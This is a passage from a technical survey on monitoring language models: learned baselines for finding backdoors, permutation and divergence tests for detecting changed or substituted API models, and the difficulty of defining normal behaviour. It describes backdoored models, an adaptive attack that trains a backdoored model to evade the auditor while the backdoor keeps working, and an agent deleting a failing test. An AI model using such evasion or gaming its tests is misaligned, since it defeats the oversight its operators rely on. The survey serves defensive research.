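| Jailbreak by secret suffix, model 3 | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Jailbreak by secret suffix, model 5 | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The z-scores from 7 to 205 show that the suspect's internal state departs from the prediction when the trigger is present. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test, so the ranking score is a better guide to what the auditor would see. Haselhorst and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to write 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects, then ranked the groups by anomaly score. The ranking score measures how close the relevant groups came to the top, and a perfect order scores 1. If only one group were relevant, the ranking would score 0.5 with that group in third place and 0.33 with it in seventh.

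The rankings for all eight models scored well above chance. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter were about six standard deviations above the average group, although they don't set off the backdoor. An auditor could notice such a cluster and investigate. As a control, the researchers compared each ranking with the groups relevant to other backdoors. These mostly did no better than chance, so the high scores didn't come from the same prompts ranking highly for every model.

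The method also detects prompts that closely resemble a trigger, which would be a drawback in a live alarm. For six of the eight models, these near misses scored on average more than 3.6 standard deviations above normal. A help desk that used the score to block prompts would turn away many harmless ones.

The four models made for the study were also unusually easy cases, because their anchor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exact model the researchers had made them from. When the anchor for two of these models was Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger's z-scores fell to between 3 and 4, and the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. The two secret-suffix models have the highest ranking scores in the table, but their anchor was a separately trained relative. Two separately trained relatives can refuse harmful requests differently even if neither has a backdoor, so some of that signal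 may not come from tampering.

Other choices favoured the method too. The researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, although the language model that wrote the prompts had no information about the backdoors. The same model also labelled which groups were relevant, and most results come from a single training run. The signal was weak for censorship in two unaltered Chinese models. DeepSeek's ranking score was 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

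An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect to stay close to the anchor. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model. In one version the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. Their conclusion that this training ruins the backdoor seems too strong, because a backdoor that works about half the time can still do harm.

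### What the training removes

A fixed mean treats all variation between prompts as noise. Suppose one coordinate of the activation depends on the subject of the prompt and has a standard deviation of 10 over ordinary prompts, and a hidden behaviour adds 2 to it. The shift is 0.2 standard deviations. A trained reference that can predict the coordinate for each prompt to within about 0.1 would leave a residual of 2, or 20 times its usual error. A covariance matrix can remove some of the variation by using correlations between coordinates, but it does not take the prompt as input, so it cannot predict the activation for a particular prompt.

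The training also removes harmless differences between the two models. Further training shifts activations slightly on almost every prompt, and those shifts would be part of every score if an auditor compared the suspect with an untouched anchor. Haselhorst and colleagues trained an entire transformer, instead of fitting a fixed linear map between the two models, so that the reference could absorb these shifts.

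This is a good argument for training, but nobody has yet measured how large the benefit is. The study does not directly compare the learned baseline with a Mahalanobis distance on the same models and prompts. For the groups that the researchers followed during training, the signal stayed above the top-5% threshold throughout and levelled off after a few thousand examples. Much of the signal may therefore come from having a clean relative of the suspect, which an operator could also use without training. Comparing the suspect with the untouched anchor across all eight models would settle this.

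### When to train a baseline

The experiments took tens of GPU-hours in total, which is affordable for a company deciding whether to deploy a model. The harder requirements are full access to the suspect's internal states and a closely related model that the auditor trusts. Each new suspect also needs its own training run, and scoring each prompt requires running two models.

Training a baseline is most likely to help in a one-off audit for narrow hidden behaviour, when a clean ancestor of the model is available. If the unusual behaviour also occurs on ordinary prompts, the reference will learn to imitate it and the prediction residual will disappear. For scoring live traffic against a set of trusted examples, an operator should begin with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, since EleutherAI's flows and autoencoders take more work to build and detected no more.

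The boundary between these options is not sharp. A mean and covariance fitted to trusted data are also a model of normal behaviour, even though an operator can compute them in one pass without gradients. They only just count as training-free under the definition used here. Mallen and colleagues' best detector is even closer to the boundary, because it also used true-or-false labels for Alice's questions to compute its probes.

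## Can divergence over many outputs show that a deployed system has changed?

The detectors described so far score one prompt or reply at a time, so someone has to decide how unusual a single case may be. An operator who only wants to know whether the system still behaves as it did last month can instead compare a batch of current outputs with a reference batch from last month. A statistical test then estimates how much the two batches would differ by chance if the system had not changed.

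### The permutation test

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that both samples come from the same distribution. A permutation test checks this assumption as follows.

1. The operator chooses some prompts and never alters them.
2. The operator sends each prompt several times and saves the results as the reference sample.
3. At a later date, the operator sends the same prompts again to get a new sample.
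4. A program computes a statistic that measures how far apart the two samples are.
5. The program pools the two samples, deals the results at random into two new groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic, many times over.
6. The share of these shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Suppose the help-desk operator sends one prompt three times in March, and the log probability of the first word of the reply is −0.50, −0.51 and −0.52. Sending the same prompt three times in April gives −0.58, −0.60 and −0.62, so the means differ by 0.09. If nothing has changed, the labels "March" and "April" are arbitrary, and all 20 ways of splitting the six values into two groups of three were equally likely. Only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped give a difference as large as 0.09, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

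An operator who raises an alarm only when the p-value is 0.05 or less has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. With three results per month, the p-value can never be that low, however large the change. With ten per month, there are 184,756 splits, and the p-value can fall to about 0.00001.

This solves STAR's threshold problem. The operator gets a known false-positive rate without judging any output to be normal, because "normal" now means "distributed as in March". But that rate is guaranteed only if results from the two months are interchangeable when nothing has changed. If all the March requests went to one server on a quiet night, an ordinary difference between servers could look like a new model, so it is safer to spread the requests across servers and times.

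### Tests on the text of responses

Model Equality Testing, which Gao and colleagues published in 2024, applies this idea to text. Its statistic is the MMD with the kernel that counts matching positions, and it compares a response only with other responses to the same prompt. The model had to continue fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages for up to 50 tokens. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, was set to 1, so the model sampled from its unaltered probabilities and identical requests usually gave different text. To account for this variation, the test uses about ten responses per prompt on each side.

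After one pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change in Llama-3 8B more than half the time. It did so even when the examples were code and the test prompts were encyclopaedia text, so the operator may not have to guess which subjects a change affects.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Those figures are out of date, but the audit's design is still useful. Running a model at 16-bit precision is common and mostly harmless, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision model and the 16-bit one. On programming problems, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two providers explained only 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. Two services can make different mistakes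 equally often, which gives a large MMD but no difference in accuracy.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, reduce each response to simple statistics such as word count, sentiment and perplexity under GPT-2, an old model. They compare two samples of responses on one statistic at a time, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For word count, the test calculates the share of responses in each sample that have at most a given number of words, then takes the largest gap between the two shares across all word counts.

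The researchers collected 22,000 invented reviews, news stories and tweets from each of five OpenAI models, four of which OpenAI had retired by January 2024. For perplexity, the gap between text-davinci-003 and its successor was 0.365, while two halves of one model's output never differed by more than 0.015. They then mixed the two models' texts to simulate the provider switching models during collection. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the test detected a shift of four or five percentage points in the mixture but missed a shift of one point.

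The measured gaps were almost exactly proportional to the share of texts replaced. Replacing 4% of the texts should produce a gap of 4% of 0.365, or about 0.015, and replacing 1% should produce about 0.004. The researchers measured both values. With samples of this size, a gap must exceed about 0.013 to be significant at the 5% level. However, the experiment was slightly too easy because each model had written only 22,000 texts, so the two samples must have shared most of their items. This overlap removed much of the random variation between them. With fresh texts in both samples, the test would sometimes miss a 4% replacement.

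Testing more statistics raises the chance of a false alarm. If an operator runs twelve independent tests at a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Dima and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% but makes each test less sensitive.

### Tests on log probabilities

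Log-probability tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, needs far fewer requests. The operator sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the log probabilities that come with it. These do not depend on which token the model happens to pick, so the only noise left is the small fluctuation between identical requests. The operator averages each token's log probability over ten requests in each period. The statistic is the mean absolute difference between these averages:

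S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the earlier and later averages for token i, and n is the number of different tokens the service listed. The permutation test then shuffles the 20 requests.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. Log-probability tracking had an overall AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. It could reliably detect the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas Model Equality Testing could do so only when half the weights were missing. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. Running it hourly would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. Its main weakness was in detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices.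 On the smallest model, one step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers also tracked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They had no record of when these endpoints had changed, so they used a much cruder rule than the permutation test. They reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the listed probabilities typically changed by a factor of 2.7. One step of fine-tuning would almost certainly not change them that much, so the sensitivity found in the laboratory does not apply to this survey.

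It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and no provider confirmed any of them. Two declined to give details and two did not reply. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change to the software that converts tokens to text. A test for any difference will also detect changes like this one.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

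Most services return only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) come close to the same sensitivity without log probabilities by looking for prompts where the two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability. They call these prompts border inputs and the method B3IT.

The method relies on low temperatures. A model gives each token a score, and at temperature T the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e^(d/T), where d is the difference between their scores. Suppose T is 0.01 and two tokens are tied, so each appears half the time. If a small change to the model raises one score by 0.05, the ratio becomes e⁵, or about 148 to 1, and that token appears more than 99% of the time. If one token had already been ahead by 1, it would have appeared practically every time both before and after the change, and the operator would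 not have detected the change.

Rounding and the fluctuation between identical requests make exact ties fairly common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. B3IT therefore uses the noise that log-probability tracking has to average out. To find border inputs, the researchers sent very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that gave different answers. They found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried. For each endpoint, they collected 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and each later check used three new answers per prompt. One prompt would not be enough, since three answers from an unchanged 50:50 prompt are identical a quarter of the time.

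On an extended version of the earlier benchmark, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while a low-temperature version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 for $67 a year. Daily checks of 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days also found eight lasting changes. One matches the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. This is the only confirmed case, but log-probability tracking had none.

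After a change, a border input may no longer be on a border, so the operator may have to search for new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint. It also adds up the evidence so that the operator can check the total at any time.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, prompt a model to pick a letter, a number or a colour, because different models tend to pick different answers. They compare the answers with those from an endpoint they trust to serve the advertised model. With five questions and 250 requests, costing between $0.003 and $0.048, the test distinguished most pairs of 16 current models. However, an endpoint serving the correct model could also fail if its settings had changed, and for some models a minor change was enough.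 A failure therefore shows that the two distributions of answers differ, but the operator has to find out why.

### How rare anomalies disappear in a batch

New weights or a new system prompt can affect every response, so a few requests may be enough to detect them. A fault that affects only some responses is much harder to detect, because the normal responses dilute its effect on the divergence.

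Let q be the distribution of normal outputs and a the distribution of anomalous ones. If a share ε of outputs is anomalous, the operator sees the mixture

p = (1 − ε)q + εa

Dividing by q gives p/q = 1 + εr, where r = a/q − 1. The average of r over normal outputs is zero, because a and q both add up to 1. The KL divergence of the mixture from normal is the average of (1 + εr) ln(1 + εr) over normal outputs. When εr is small, this expression is close to εr + ε²r²/2. The first term averages to zero, which leaves

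KL(p‖q) ≈ ε²χ²/2, where χ² = Σ (a − q)²/q

The quantity χ² measures how different the anomalies are from normal outputs, regardless of how common they are. The divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the anomalies' share ε, so anomalies that are ten times rarer produce a divergence about a hundred times smaller.

Suppose the help desk normally refers one customer in 11 to a human colleague, and a fault makes the model refer the customer every time it occurs. The operator records only whether each reply is a referral. Then χ² is 11 − 1 = 10, and the divergence is about 5ε². The table gives exact values.

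| Anomalous outputs | Referrals | Divergence from normal (nats) | Outputs needed for 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.40 | 2 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 0.040 | 75 |
| 1% | 10.0% | 0.00049 | 6,200 |
| 0.1% | 9.2% | 0.0000050 | 600,000 |

Evidence from independent outputs adds up, so the last column is 3 nats divided by the divergence. At 3 nats, the outputs are about 20 times (e³) as probable under the fault as under normal operation. A test also needs roughly 3 nats to catch the fault 80% of the time at a false-positive rate of 5%. The figures assume that the operator knows the normal rate of referrals exactly. If the operator estimates it from an earlier sample of the same size, both samples must be about twice as large.

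A better choice of what to count can greatly reduce these numbers. If the anomalous replies all had some feature that occurs in only one normal reply in 1,000, about 180 outputs would be enough when 1% of replies are anomalous, instead of 6,200. But the operator has to choose the feature before knowing what the fault looks like.

*API-TAIL* (2026) counts replies that are very improbable under the model that supposedly wrote them. Many faults might produce such replies, but the method is designed to catch a provider that sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model locally, measures how many standard deviations more surprising each reply is than the model's entropy would predict, and counts the replies that score above 3.

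Honest providers also use different settings, such as temperature and penalties for repeated words, which shift the scores of all replies together. *API-TAIL* first finds the temperature at which the batch's scores average about zero, which removes most of that shift. It sets its threshold using replies generated under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. On 26 honest commercial endpoints, the false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9%.

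The table shows how often it caught a dishonest provider when replies were at most 30 tokens long.

| Advertised model and substitute | 5% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 200 requests | 25% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the older Qwen3.6-27B | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by a smaller Gemma | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
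| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dilution is clearest in the first row, where the two models are most alike. An adapted version of Model Equality Testing, calibrated on the same honest configurations, never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. This version used only two responses per prompt, but a separate check on Qwen with ten per prompt also detected nothing, even at 25% substitution. A few odd responses hardly change the MMD, and the calibration has to allow for every difference that an honest provider might cause.

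*API-TAIL* can also miss substitutions. When replies were longer and the older Qwen model came from its developer's own platform, the method never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. It requires the advertised model's weights, so an outsider can't use it to check a closed model.

### Tests on live traffic

A company that runs its own system can apply the test to the system's replies to real users. This needs no extra requests and covers subjects that nobody thought to include in a fixed set of prompts, as well as any rare trigger that users happen to send. A provider also can't evade the test by recognising the prompts and treating them specially, as it could with the prompt "x".

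The drawback is that the inputs vary. The overall distribution of replies is

P(y) = Σ π(x) P(y | x)

where π(x) is the share of prompt x in the traffic and P(y | x) is the system's distribution of replies to that prompt. Fixed prompts keep π the same, so a real difference in the replies must come from the system. With live traffic, it may come from the users. Suppose that answers about tax forms average 300 words and all other answers average 100. If the share of tax questions rises from 10% to 30%, the average reply grows from 120 words to 160. A two-sample test on length would soon raise an alarm, although the model would answer every individual question exactly as before.

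Model Equality Testing cannot be applied directly to live traffic, because its kernel gives a similarity of zero to any two responses with different prompts, and users rarely send the same prompt twice. If its privacy rules allow it, the company could save a sample of last month's prompts and send them again, which would be the fixed-prompt test with more realistic prompts. Otherwise, it could compare tax answers only with earlier tax answers, but somebody would have to define the categories, and the mix of questions within each one could still change.

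Another option is to ignore differences that do no harm. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) points out that tests for a change in data often raise false alarms over minor differences. It proposes giving every item an outlier score and checking only whether the new sample has substantially more outliers than the reference. A seasonal rush of ordinary tax questions should then pass. But the test would also pass a fault that replaced varied answers with one bland, typical answer, because the number of outliers would fall.

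Sometimes the operator wants to detect a change in the users' prompts. An attacker may refine a jailbreak over many attempts, none of which is suspicious enough for a filter that examines one prompt at a time to flag. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents a test that compares the model's internal states on a batch of incoming prompts with its states on a reference batch that contains no attacks. The test adapts to the data, so the operator doesn't have to specify in advance what an attack looks like. It also identifies the features in which the two batches differ.

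On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, this test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features it found divided the jailbreaks into two nearly perpendicular groups, one of direct requests and one of requests wrapped in an elaborate set-up. The same division appeared in harmless prompts. An attack-free reference still has to match current traffic in every other respect, or the test may raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as the start of tax season. The features could help an operator recognise such a case, since they would relate to tax forms rather than jailbreaks. Dilution is a problem here too, and the paper lists it among the main difficulties because attacks are a small part of most traffic.

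### Three bugs that routine evaluation missed

In August 2025, users of the language model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three infrastructure bugs, none of which involved a deliberate change to a model.

The first bug began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August sent many more requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The second bug started on 25 August and occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so a reply in English might contain a Thai word. The third came from code that the company deployed at about the same time, which triggered a compiler fault that could exclude the most probable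 token.

Anthropic ran checks using benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and it released changes to small groups of users first. It gives several reasons why these steps did not reveal the problem.

- The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged reply could still score well.
- Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, which made the complaints look random.
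- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.
- Nobody at first connected the surge in complaints on 29 August with a routine change to the way servers shared their load.

Dilution may explain why the first bug was so hard to see in its early weeks. If a misrouted reply had been as distinctive as a faulty one in the help-desk example, an evaluation would have needed about 9,600 replies to collect three nats of evidence when 0.8% of replies were misrouted, and 32 when 16% were. The real misrouted replies were probably less distinctive, given how often the model recovered, so an evaluation may have needed many more.

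A company with millions of users has enough live replies for such a test. But the replies were not all independent, because the routing was "sticky" and a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Ten bad replies in one conversation are weaker evidence than ten in separate conversations. The mix of requests also changes from day to day, and a shift of one percentage point would be as large as the signal. A very sensitive test on fixed prompts would remove the effect of the changing mix, but it might raise an alarm after every harmless server update.

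Anthropic's remedies include evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and continuous evaluation of the systems that serve real users. The company has also added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Thai words are so rare in normal English replies that a few hundred outputs could reveal a fault that puts them in even 1% of replies, but Anthropic added those tests only after it knew what to look for.

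## What counts as normal behaviour for a general-purpose model?

An operator testing whether a model's behaviour has changed can use last month's outputs as the definition of normal. To judge whether a single reply is unusual, the operator needs a definition that also covers requests nobody has made before. The survey *Safeguarding large language models* calls it "generally very difficult, if not impossible" to define out-of-distribution data for a language model. One reason is that the training data are too vast for anyone to say exactly what they leave out. According to the survey, the problem is more manageable for a specific use, where anything irrelevant to the main task can count as unusual.

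### Six definitions and one coding assistant

Suppose a company gives its programmers a coding assistant that runs on a general-purpose model. One programmer asks it for a sonnet for a colleague's leaving card, and another asks for a letter threatening a supplier with legal action. The assistant writes both. The operator knows the following:

- The last 100,000 requests included 40 for sonnets and 150 for legal letters.
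- The 200 trusted examples all concern programming.
- The developer's specification allows any kind of writing except legal documents.
- An earlier version refused to write poems but drafted letters of every kind.
- Similar models from other companies write both on request.

| Definition of normal | Sonnet | Legal letter |
|---|---|---|
| What is frequent in the traffic | Anomaly | Anomaly |
| What the trusted examples contain | Anomaly | Anomaly |
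| What the developer's specification allows | Normal | Anomaly |
| What an earlier version did | Anomaly | Normal |
| What fits the task in hand | Normal | Normal |
| What similar models do | Normal | Normal |

The definitions produce every possible pair of verdicts, though they all describe the same two replies.

How frequent a request appears depends on how the operator groups requests. If the operator logs sonnets under "creative writing", along with jokes and product names, the category might make up 3% of traffic and a sonnet would look normal. Rare kinds of request can also add up. If 5% of requests belong to kinds that each account for less than 0.1% of traffic, an alarm for every such kind would flag 5% of all requests.

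A trusted set reflects what the people who compiled it thought to include, so adding ten poems to the 200 examples might make the sonnet normal without any change to the model. Using an earlier version as the baseline has a different weakness, because a corrected mistake counts as a departure from it. Similar models may share a fault, so comparing them won't reveal the error if they all cite the same non-existent court case in the letter.

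A specification is a set of rules, so the operator can apply it to cases that have never occurred, without using a divergence measure. But it usually leaves most behaviour unspecified. For example, an assistant that suddenly answered every programming question in rhyme might not break any rule.

Fit with the task is probably closest to what a user means by normal. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, define it for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. Since most tasks can be done correctly in several ways, they define normal as a set of valid executions. An agent fixing a failing test may read the test first or the code first, and both orders belong to the set. The agent departs from the task at the first step after which its actions no longer match any valid execution.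 Deleting the test would be such a step. (They call this departure "drift", although it happens within a single run.)

For most tasks, nobody can list every step that fits, so something has to judge each step. El Hamraoui and colleagues train a small language model to do this, so their definition doesn't provide a training-free score. Their model also starts from a point that a separate detector has flagged as where the behaviour may have departed from normal.

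### Normal for all traffic or for one request

The table mixes two kinds of normality. Marginal normality is defined relative to P(y), the distribution of replies across all traffic, and conditional normality relative to P(y | c), the distribution of replies in a particular situation c, which can include the prompt, the user and the available tools.

Sonnets are rare in the coding assistant's traffic, but the assistant almost always writes one when a user asks for it. A detector that uses only the marginal distribution of replies would flag that sonnet. It would also miss a Python function given in answer to the same request, because Python functions are the assistant's most common reply.

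For a prompt x and a reply y, the total improbability is a sum of two parts:

−ln P(x, y) = −ln P(x) − ln P(y | x)

At a rate of 40 in 100,000 prompts, a request for a sonnet contributes 7.8 nats of surprisal. If the assistant responds with a sonnet 99% of the time, the reply adds 0.01. Suppose also that 20% of prompts are bug reports and that the assistant answers one in a million of them with a sonnet. In that case, the bug report contributes 1.6 nats and the sonnet adds 13.8. An alarm set at a total of 7 nats would go off in both cases, but the assistant did something unusual only in the second.

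Conditional normality therefore seems the better choice, but it requires far more data. With 20 kinds of task, 5 groups of users and 8 sets of tools, there are 800 combinations. LCF used 200 examples for its general reference, and 200 for each combination would be 160,000 examples. Collecting them would take only 160,000 requests if every combination were equally common, but at the rate in the example, the operator would need 500,000 requests to collect 200 sonnets. Separate references are still sometimes unavoidable, as LCF's results on emails and code questions showed.

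Merging conditions gives the operator more examples per condition but makes the reference less sensitive. Suppose replies about code average 400 words and letters average 200, each with a standard deviation of 50. A 200-word reply about code is then four standard deviations below the average for code. If the operator pools equal numbers of both, the mean is 300 and the standard deviation is 112, so the same reply is only 0.9 standard deviations below the mean.

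The model's own probabilities give P(y | x) for any prompt without the need to collect examples, but a backdoored model may assign a high probability to its malicious reply.

### The same problem in computer networks

Researchers in network security faced these difficulties earlier. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detection was popular in research on network intrusion but rare in working networks. One reason they gave was that the volume of traffic and the mix of applications can vary enormously over short periods, even within a single network, which makes it hard to find a stable notion of normal.

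Another reason was what they called a semantic gap. A detector reports that some activity is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. A large transfer at midnight may come from a thief copying files or from a new backup program. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to keep a detector's scope narrow and to be clear about the threat it is meant to find.

Both problems apply to the coding assistant. Its users can ask for anything they can put into words, and the sonnet is unusual but harmless. However, the assistant's operator has an advantage over many network operators, because the prompt often explains an odd reply, as the request for the leaving card explains the sonnet.

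### Rare relative to what?

Detectors can count how often each kind of request occurs, but counting doesn't work for activation vectors because the exact same vector almost never occurs twice. For such continuous data, detectors often use density, which is probability per unit of volume. Using density requires choosing how to measure volume.

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) starts from the idea that anomalies "are not concentrated". Making this precise requires comparing the data's distribution Q with a reference measure μ. The density h(x) is the probability Q gives to a small region around x divided by the amount μ gives to the same region. A point x is an anomaly if h(x) is at or below a threshold ρ.

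This turns anomaly detection into a classification problem. Suppose we mix real data with artificial points drawn from μ, in the proportion 1 to ρ, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The best possible classifier assigns a point x the probability h(x)/(h(x) + ρ) of being real, which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > ρ. A density threshold is therefore equivalent to a comparison with an alternative source of data, even if nobody has mentioned one.

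The choice of the alternative μ can reverse which of two requests counts as more anomalous. Sonnets make up 0.04% of the coding assistant's requests and legal letters 0.15%. If μ gives every kind of request the same probability, the sonnet is more anomalous. But if μ is the traffic of a general chatbot, where sonnets make up 0.02% of requests and legal letters 1.5%, the letter is more anomalous. The sonnets' share of requests is twice as large for the coding assistant as for the chatbot (h = 2), while the letters' share is a tenth as large (h = 0.1), so a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the letter.

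Using a uniform reference doesn't avoid the choice, because the result still depends on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show this with the formula for a change of variables. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, so that every value has density 1, and let Y = X². The density of Y is

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |dy/dx| = 1/(2x)

At x = 0.1 the density is now 5, and at x = 1 it is 0.5, although the two points had equal density before squaring. The densities differ because squaring pushes small numbers closer together. The values from 0.10 to 0.11 now occupy an interval of length 0.0021, and those from 0.99 to 1.00 occupy one of length 0.0199, but each interval still holds 1% of the probability. A rule that flags densities below 0.6 would flag every x above 0.83 if the operator records Y, and nothing if the operator records X.

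The same thing can happen with quantities that operators use in practice. In the help-desk example, average log probabilities had a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If they follow a bell curve, replies at −0.5 and −1.3 have the same density. Some operators would instead record perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the average log probability. The two replies then have perplexities of 1.65 and 3.67, and the first has 2.2 times the density of the second. A density threshold could then flag the second reply and pass the first, even though perplexity contains the same information as the average log probability.

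Le Lan and Dinh prove a much more general version. For almost any choice of scores, some reversible change of coordinates gives every point a density equal to its chosen score. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Both results hold even when the detector has the exact true distribution, so more data would not help.

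The proofs assume continuous data with a positive density everywhere, so they apply to activations more directly than to text. They also allow very contrived coordinates, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely choose inputs to mislead a detector. But Le Lan and Dinh also construct an image for which a density threshold produces strange results in an ordinary coordinate system. Nearly all the image's pixels are shades of black, and about one in a thousand is white. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a density threshold can flag only one dark shade of grey. The white pixels are rare, but they occupy such a small region of colour space that their density equals that of the black ones.

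The choice of categories has a similar effect for text. Two similar inputs can count as identical or different depending on how they are tokenised, much as the operator could log the sonnet under "sonnets" or "creative writing".

A ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a reversible change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. KL and JS divergence depend on the densities only through such ratios, so they keep their values. The Mahalanobis distance stays the same under a linear change, such as switching from metres to feet, but squaring the data can change it. But a ratio needs a second distribution, so the operator has to state what the data are being compared with.

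### No score detects every anomaly

Suppose the help desk approves half of its refund requests and denies the rest. Either decision has a log probability of −0.69. If a fault then makes the model deny every request, each reply still scores −0.69. A detector that uses this score will flag faulty replies exactly as often as normal ones, whatever its threshold.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that every detector that computes a score from a single output has a blind spot. Whatever the scoring function, and even if the normal distribution is known perfectly, some other distribution produces the same distribution of scores as normal data, so the detector does no better than chance against it.

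The proof assumes that different outputs can share a score, as "approved" and "denied" do here, and that anomalies can have any distribution. Some method may still detect a given anomaly. A detector that flagged denials would catch this fault, but it would also flag half of the normal replies and miss a fault that approved everything. The result concerns single outputs, so it doesn't rule out tests on batches. Ten denials in a row would be strong evidence of a fault, since a working help desk would produce them only once in 1,024 times.

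Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector can be perfect if the anomalous source sometimes produces outputs that the normal one could produce. Researchers disagree about how often this overlap occurs. The debate began when image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models, because they would not expect a house number to appear in even a very large sample of animal and vehicle pictures. Le Lan and Dinh are more sceptical that the two distributions are separate, since even slight random noise in the pixels would make every image possible under both.

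For a general-purpose model, overlap between normal and faulty behaviour is hard to avoid, because the same refusal, sonnet or command to delete a file can be correct in one conversation and a fault in another. Conditioning on the conversation removes some of this overlap but requires more data, as described above.

The natural reply to these results is that a detector only has to find the anomalies that actually happen. These have causes, such as a planted backdoor or a fault in the serving software, which often leave recognisable traces. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers specify which anomalies matter. If the operator can write down the distributions of both normal and anomalous behaviour, thresholding the ratio of their densities gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-positive rate. But an operator who relies on this reply is making assumptions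 about what anomalies look like.

Experiments with image classifiers suggest that the trade-off also affects ordinary anomalies. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to the internal features of four classifiers. Keeping only the directions most useful for a particular collection of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But in one classifier, the 32 directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on two others, so an operator who doesn't yet know the anomaly can't choose the directions well.

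In another test, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was only 0.537, because the training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. A language model learns to predict text of every kind, so its activations probably discard less information. Still, the distance to normal activations measures how unusual an input's features are, and the operator has to hope that this also indicates whether the input came from a different source.

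### A separate baseline for each goal

Agents often work towards a stated goal, which offers a practical way to condition on the task. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework developed at the bank Barclays for supervising agents, keeps a baseline B_g for each goal g. The baseline records how often the agent performs each kind of action, which tools it uses and in what order. MI9 then computes the JS divergence between recent behaviour and the baseline for the current goal.

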